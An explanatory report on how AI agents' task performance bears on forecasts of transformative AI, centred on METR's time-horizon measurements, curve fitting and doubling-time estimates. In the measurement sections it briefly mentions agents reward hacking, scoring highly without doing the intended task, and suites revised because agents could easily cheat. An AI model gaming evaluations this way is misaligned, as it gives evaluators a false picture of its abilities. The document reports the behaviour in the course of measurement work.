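# What AI agents' task performance says about when transformative AI will arrive

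## What would agent performance tell us about the arrival of transformative AI?

Researchers measure AI agents by the tasks they finish on their own, and forecasters use the results to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out a task over many steps without help. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent repairing a faulty program reads the code, runs it, tries a change, checks the result and carries on. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines agents in much the same way and uses "agentic AI" only for several agents working together. How much independence a system needs to count as an agent is a matter of choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only systems that make consequential decisions without constant input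 from a user and can break a broad objective, such as making money, into smaller goals.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky offered a definition along these lines in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses it alongside later ones, including a proposal to call AI transformative once it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and fairly objects that a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" is too vague to forecast easily. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explains that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution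 and 1% after it, so transformative AI would be AI capable of another tenfold acceleration. From today's rate, that means world output growing by 20 to 30% a year, the figure in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* An economy growing at 25% a year doubles in about three years, compared with more than twenty years at 3%.

Nobody can observe that growth in advance, so forecasters watch for signposts, observations that should shift their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed some of his in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He would expect transformative AI earlier if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also wanted good data on coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it) and was watching whether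 the length of the tasks agents complete kept growing at its recent pace.

### Two routes from capable agents to transformation

In the more familiar route, companies give agents the work they now pay people to do, output grows, and owners reinvest the proceeds in more machines and agents. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this route matters most. It estimates that research and development explains only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that the US economy spends some 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. Automating labour broadly should therefore raise growth the most, perhaps tenfold or more. If that is right, people will see transformation coming, because waves of automation will disrupt ordinary jobs first.

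The policy institute RAND compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous agents can replace workers completely. In its model, autonomy added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. RAND meant this as an upper bound, assuming safe and successful deployment, but growth would still be well below Cotra's threshold.

The other route is for agents to take over the work of building better AI, which then does that work faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this could compress years of advances into months. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years. The process has already begun in part. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development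 work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, r. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the automated workforce, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, good ideas run out faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

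Other constraints could also get in the way. Experiments need computing power, training runs can last three months or more, data may run short and some tasks may be hard to automate. Epoch AI puts most weight on experiments. It calculates that the loop fizzles out before software efficiency has improved tenfold if researchers can substitute thought for computing power no more easily than US manufacturers substitute machines for workers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence here mixed, which seems right, since nobody has measured how far AI researchers can make do with smaller experiments.

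*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when automated labour is unlimited but some tasks still need humans. The ceiling is L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is the human research workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is how easily one task substitutes for another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If no task can substitute for any other (σ = 0), people move to the remaining tenth and total capacity is at most ten times the human level. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times the human level. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the ceiling by ten when σ = 0, so the last few tasks that agents cannot do may matter more than all the tasks they have already mastered.

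Epoch AI also argued that automating parts of research had so far produced no dramatic acceleration. More recent evidence weakens that argument. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This falls short of a runaway loop, but it makes the research route harder to dismiss.

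Automating AI research would transform the world outside the AI companies only if the resulting systems went on to do other work, which is usually expected to be science and technology in general. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that could replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Tests on software and machine-learning tasks are fairly direct evidence about the automation of AI research, but a forecast about the automation of paid work needs results from bookkeeping, customer service and many other jobs.

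### The milestones that forecasters use

"Transformative" is too loose a word to build a model around, so forecasters date narrower achievements. Three recur in the AI Futures Project's work.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say that an Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A few months earlier, the AI Futures Project had given a stricter definition for its model, which requires the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, to keep the work moving as fast as human coders would without any AI.

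A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. In the AI Futures Project's model, this means that with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The definition doesn't require it to do all those jobs at once, because there may not be enough chips.

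All of these describe what an AI could do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, or in Cotra's version by the effect it could have. A company could have an Automated Coder while the economy kept growing at 3%. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that surpasses people in general may not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation keep their present pace. Or, if Epoch AI is right, automation will upend a large part of the labour market before anyone builds AI that can do all of a researcher's job. The forecast date of an Automated Coder is therefore a poor estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, though readers often treat the two as the same.

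### From exam scores to task length

For years, the usual evidence of AI progress was a score on a set of questions. By early 2025, those scores had become hard to interpret. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that models beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), finds several faults in ordinary benchmarks. Their tasks are often artificial, and their makers sometimes pick questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. The most serious problem for forecasting is that models soon reach the top of the scale, so no single benchmark can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

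The idea of using time instead has roots in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, starting from the computation that a human brain performs. Her main estimate multiplied the computation per second of the model's experience by the number of seconds in one "effective horizon", and then by the number of horizons that training requires. An effective horizon is roughly how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called the horizon's length her biggest source of uncertainty. A year contains about 30 million seconds, and her central estimates ran from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon. She also thought that models trained on short horizons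 could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work, so her report already used horizon length to separate useful AI from transformative AI.

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) uses time to measure what finished systems can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything. Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most of the individual tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system, and a one-year AGI can do basically everything. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to one minute. He expected task length to be the main difficulty because staying coherent over time is hard even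 for people and because, as Cotra had argued, training on long tasks costs more.

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that tasks of equal length can differ enormously. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to design a new kind of laser sensor, but designing the sensor requires building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo granted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time. He claimed only that it would become able to do them closer together than one would otherwise expect, and the value of task length as an indicator depends on that weaker claim.

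METR, which credits both forerunners, made the idea measurable as a "time horizon", the time humans take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. This does not make o3 a 110-minute AGI, because Ngo's standard was beating most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR measures a 50% success rate on tasks mostly from software. But the measure places six years of models on one scale, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend. The AI Futures Project says it dropped comparisons with the brain because by 2025 the trend in agents' results was better evidence of how far away the milestones were.

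### How far should one result move an estimate?

A result, however impressive, is evidence that transformative AI will arrive early only to the extent that the result is more likely if arrival is early than if it is late.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years ("early") and a 70% chance that it takes longer ("late"). An agent then completes, unaided, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month. The forecaster judges that such a result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if arrival is early, and 20% if it is late. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 3 gives 90 to 70, so the probability of early arrival rises to 56%. Had the agent failed, the ratio would have been 40/80, and the probability would have dropped to 18%. A record exam score that the forecaster thought 95% likely under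 early arrival and 90% likely under late would raise the estimate only from 30% to 31%, even if it received more news coverage than the software project.

In practice, people argue about the likelihoods. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then. So it must count slightly in favour that some researchers there do expect one, but only slightly, because a field this large would probably contain such optimists whether or not one was coming.

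The faster growth in time horizons from 2024 is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo thought it might be the start of runaway growth, but in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update he leaned against that reading. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including some where runaway growth would not be expected. Companies had also just expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they could not keep doing at the same pace. If both explanations predict the same curve, the curve provides little evidence for one over the other.

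### From a test score to a date

To predict an arrival date from an agent's results, a forecaster has to argue from a test score to real work, from real work to automation, and from automation to a date, and any of these inferences can be wrong.

METR's tasks may not represent the work that transformative AI would need to do. METR (2026) reports that its tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software and research, and that the same method gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

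Employers may not give agents work even when the agents can do it. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that people still do many tasks far shorter than the measured time horizon partly because the headline figure allows agents to fail half the time. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, according to METR. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

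The last step, predicting a date, depends heavily on assumptions that current data barely constrain. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter for how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. To predict when economic growth will then reach 20 or 30% a year, forecasters still have to guess how long laboratories, supply chains and regulators will take.

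## How is an agent's time horizon measured?

METR infers an agent's time horizon from its performance on a collection of tasks. It times skilled people on the tasks, has the agent attempt each one several times, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The result therefore depends on which tasks are in the collection, how long people took to do them, and whether the curve has the right shape.

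### Tasks, people and runs

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote 66 of them, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are single steps of a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. These short tasks were needed to measure early models such as GPT-2. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, each eight hours long.

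One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of about an hour, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking anything. All of them have a clear goal and an automatic check of the result.

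To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could from much the same instructions as the agents. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no human times to use, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

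Each agent METR tests is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, staff first try the agent on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, while METR now makes six, or roughly 1,000 runs in total.

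Each run must count as a success or a failure, so when a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieve. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the task's designers intended, and rescore runs where they find it.

### Fitting the curve

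METR now has a length for every task and a set of successes and failures for the agent. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale each step multiplies the length by the same factor, so tasks of three seconds and 30 hours fit on one chart. The curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, S(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at it, h is the agent's time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

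The formula implies that the odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance of success, whatever β is. Doubling the task's length divides the odds by 2^β.

If an agent has a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.74. Its chance of completing a four-hour task is therefore 1/(1 + 1.74), or 36%. The table compares it with a second agent with the same time horizon but a β of 1.6.

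| Human time for the task | Success if β = 0.8 | Success if β = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 10% |

These two agents would appear at the same height on METR's main chart, even though the first is worse at short tasks and better at long ones. Someone who wanted dependable help with half-hour tasks would much prefer the second.

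METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 80%. To find it, set S(t) to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so (t/h)^β = 1/4, and

t = h · 4^(−1/β)

For the first agent this is 120 minutes divided by 4^1.25, or about 21 minutes. For the second it is about 50 minutes.

Real agents are more like the first. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports that in August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The ratio is about 5.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β was usually between about 0.8 and 1.

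The same algebra gives a horizon for any success rate, but METR doesn't report one for 99%. For the two-hour agent with a β of 0.8, the 99% horizon would be 23 seconds. METR says that measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How far to trust the fit

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each time horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval shows roughly how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. Much of this error is common to all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more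 than the horizon of any one model.

The bootstrap treats the human times as exactly known, though many are based on only a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the intervals became 14% wider, a modest change given how wide they already were.

METR's formula implies that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's version did.

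Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in METR's suite is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how we should interpret the progress of models from GPT-4's generation, whose horizons were a few minutes. Current models passed the 30-minute mark long ago. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth, since release dates aren't used to fit the curves.

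### From the first suite to Time Horizon 1.1

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models released from 2019 onwards. When the study came out in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of just under an hour. A later revision added o3. The main result was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. The new suite has 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect,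 an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but this made relatively little difference to the results.

The new tasks made more of a difference. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and these are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
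| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by more than an hour on the new suite, although the model had not changed. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, so METR's two sets of estimates are broadly consistent, but a horizon quoted without its suite is easy to misuse. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Claude Opus 4.5's new one would suggest that the horizon had more than doubled, whereas on the new suite it grew by half. The change of suite also affected the estimated growth rate, because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

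The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. METR still called the intervals very wide and warned that the suite contained few tasks that the latest models could not do.

### Near the ceiling

That warning came true in less than a month. On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a time horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, and the figure fell to about 12 hours. The correction mattered less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would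 succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a long morning, and at the high end, on tasks that take more than a week and a half of work.

A curve can locate the 50% point only if the suite has many tasks that the agent usually completes and many that it usually fails. The suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

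The formula shows how imprecise an estimate from such data can be. If β is 0.8, an agent with a true time horizon of 12 hours would succeed at 58% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 66 hours would succeed at 84%. On ten such tasks, the first agent would average about six successes and the second about eight, a difference that luck in the choice of tasks could easily produce. The gap would be widest on tasks of about 28 hours, where the first agent would succeed about a third of the time and the second about two thirds, but the suite had few tasks that long. Most of the longest tasks' lengths were also estimates, which added to the uncertainty.

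The data from early 2026 support the claim that Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the models of mid-2025, but not a precise estimate of the gap. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

### The second-generation suite

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results come from a second-generation suite, TH2, whose tasks take people up to about 200 hours, or five working weeks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also has more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. In one, models design new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers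 grade the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments. The models did worse on judgement than on coding, so a single time horizon describes them less well than it used to.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a time horizon of 40 hours and β is still around 0.8, such a model would succeed at roughly a fifth of 200-hour tasks. TH2 would then contain tasks that the best agents usually fail, which the old suite lacked. It is unclear whether it contains enough of them to narrow the intervals, and hiring several experts for five weeks each to check how long one task takes is expensive.

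Length is also harder to interpret for tasks this long. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But Cotra points out that people can divide a month-long project into parts, write down how the parts fit together and work on them at the same time, and that a project of several years is almost always made up of smaller ones. If this were the only consideration, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts.

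Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. But it might work for a surprising number of software projects, because agents are cheap and can do far more record-keeping than people would tolerate. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that measure, a project that many people could finish quickly in parallel would count as easier than one that a single expert has to think through from start to finish.

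METR already avoids counting the most obvious bundles of short tasks as long tasks. For example, it would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A 200-hour software project is harder to classify, because some of the work may divide easily while the rest depends on decisions made at the start. A single number of hours does not distinguish between the two.

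### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run for days on a task and fail, so we can't infer its horizon from how long it runs.

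Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do every two-hour task, or that it has a 50% chance at each one. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some tasks and waste money on others. The smooth curve averages over these differences.

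The people METR timed were experts in their field but new to the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need far less time. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long such work takes a professional in an ordinary job, which makes the horizons longer than they would be if METR had timed people who knew the project.

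An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace an employee for a day, since most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

The newest point on the chart may not belong to the best model, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. The version of its page that followed the Mythos result in May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A gap of several months between points may therefore reflect a lack of measurements rather than a slowdown, so it helps to check which models METR tested.

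## How fast are time horizons growing, and how certain is the rate?

METR's most recent estimate, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, is that the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Its March 2025 estimate was about seven months. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 3.3 at the older rate and about 10 at the newer one.

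METR has published several estimates in between. Here they are for 50% horizons, with TH1 and TH1.1 standing for Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1:

| Published | Models covered | Suite | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, updated January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.3 | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | TH1 | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 | 4.6 times |
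| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | TH1.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | TH1 | 3.6 | no interval | 10 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | TH1.1 | 2.9 | no interval | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent public models | TH2 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 4.9 | 10 times |

METR still rounds the first figure to seven months, although the 196 days it reports are closer to six and a half.

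The table supports the conclusion that recent growth is faster than the 2019 to 2025 average, because even the longest doubling time in the November interval (4.9 months) is shorter than the shortest in the long-run interval (5.3 months). Whether growth sped up again during 2026 is much less clear. The headline doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months come from different task suites and start dates, so they don't establish a steady acceleration. In January 2026, METR had already estimated a doubling time of 2.9 months for models since 2024, which is shorter than its November estimate. The November interval is also wide, ranging from 5.5-fold to 50-fold growth a year.

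### How METR fits the rate

Each model contributes a single point to the trend, its time horizon plotted against its release date. METR uses the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, of which there were 11 on TH1.1, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + t/d

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date, a sets the height of the line and d is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. With only 11 points, the slope depends a good deal on where the line starts.

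The estimated doubling time depends on the start date. On METR's TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings, at 151 days each. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes, so starting from that model gives almost the same number of doublings in 749 days, or 116 days each. METR's regression also uses the models in between, so its figures differ from these, but a later start shortens its doubling times too.

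Changing the suite has a similar effect. TH1 gives a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings at 172 days each. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. With the new suite, the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 is still 196 days, though the points fit the line slightly less well. METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models.

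The TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) falls just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because the interval describes how far the rate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the rate should move less between them.

### Errors in the horizons and errors in the rate

Errors that affect all models equally don't change the estimated doubling time. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The estimated rate changes only if the error differs between early and late models.

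ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports this. If all the human times were off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the rate.

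In a note for METR (March 2026), the statistician Alexander Barry examined the curve-fitting, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the 50% point back towards the lengths of the tasks that the model actually attempted.

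Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A version that gave every model the same steepness best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating a separate steepness for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

Excluding the tasks that METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, but changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from a few research engineering tasks that reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially, which seems right. The model might also have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorisation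 in simple checks.

The task lengths are also noisy. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. In noisy data the longest values tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, this lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry put little weight on the exact number because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

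This bias matters for the rate because it affects the newest models most. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and 7.0 times if it is 7 hours 38 minutes, so the correction lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. But between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart, the same correction cuts the number of doublings from 1.2 to 0.5. An error in the last point can therefore have little effect on a rate fitted over three years, but it is often enough to undermine a claim that growth has sped up in the last few months.

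Barry's alternatives included flexible curves fitted separately to each AI, but these predicted no better than the simple version. Nguyen and Fithian did better by using one curve for all the AIs, the one that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their fuller statistical model also gives each task a hidden difficulty, which depends on human time but also varies between tasks and task families.

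The flat stretch could explain part of the faster growth after 2023, because leading models crossed it in 2024. Doublings that required little extra ability would make the trend look steeper. But if this were the only cause, growth should have slowed once models passed a half-hour horizon, and it didn't. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

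Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale with equal units, unlike temperature, where each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. If so, exponential growth in time horizons doesn't imply that AI is getting exponentially more capable. The same horizons rise in a straight line when plotted as doublings. This matters less for a forecaster who cares about a particular length of task rather than capability in general.

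### Why did growth speed up?

The change of task suite explains only a small part of the faster growth. It shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a fifth. But growth also sped up on the old suite alone, where the doubling time was 6.4 months over the whole period and 3.6 months since 2024. The 3.6-month figure is less certain because people chose 2024 as the start date after seeing time horizons begin to rise faster, and because few models came out in that period.

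Reinforcement learning is the most popular explanation for the speed-up. From late 2024, companies trained models much more heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR's tasks are mostly of that kind. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easiest. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting. This pattern fits the explanation, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results to compare with, too little to rule out a change.

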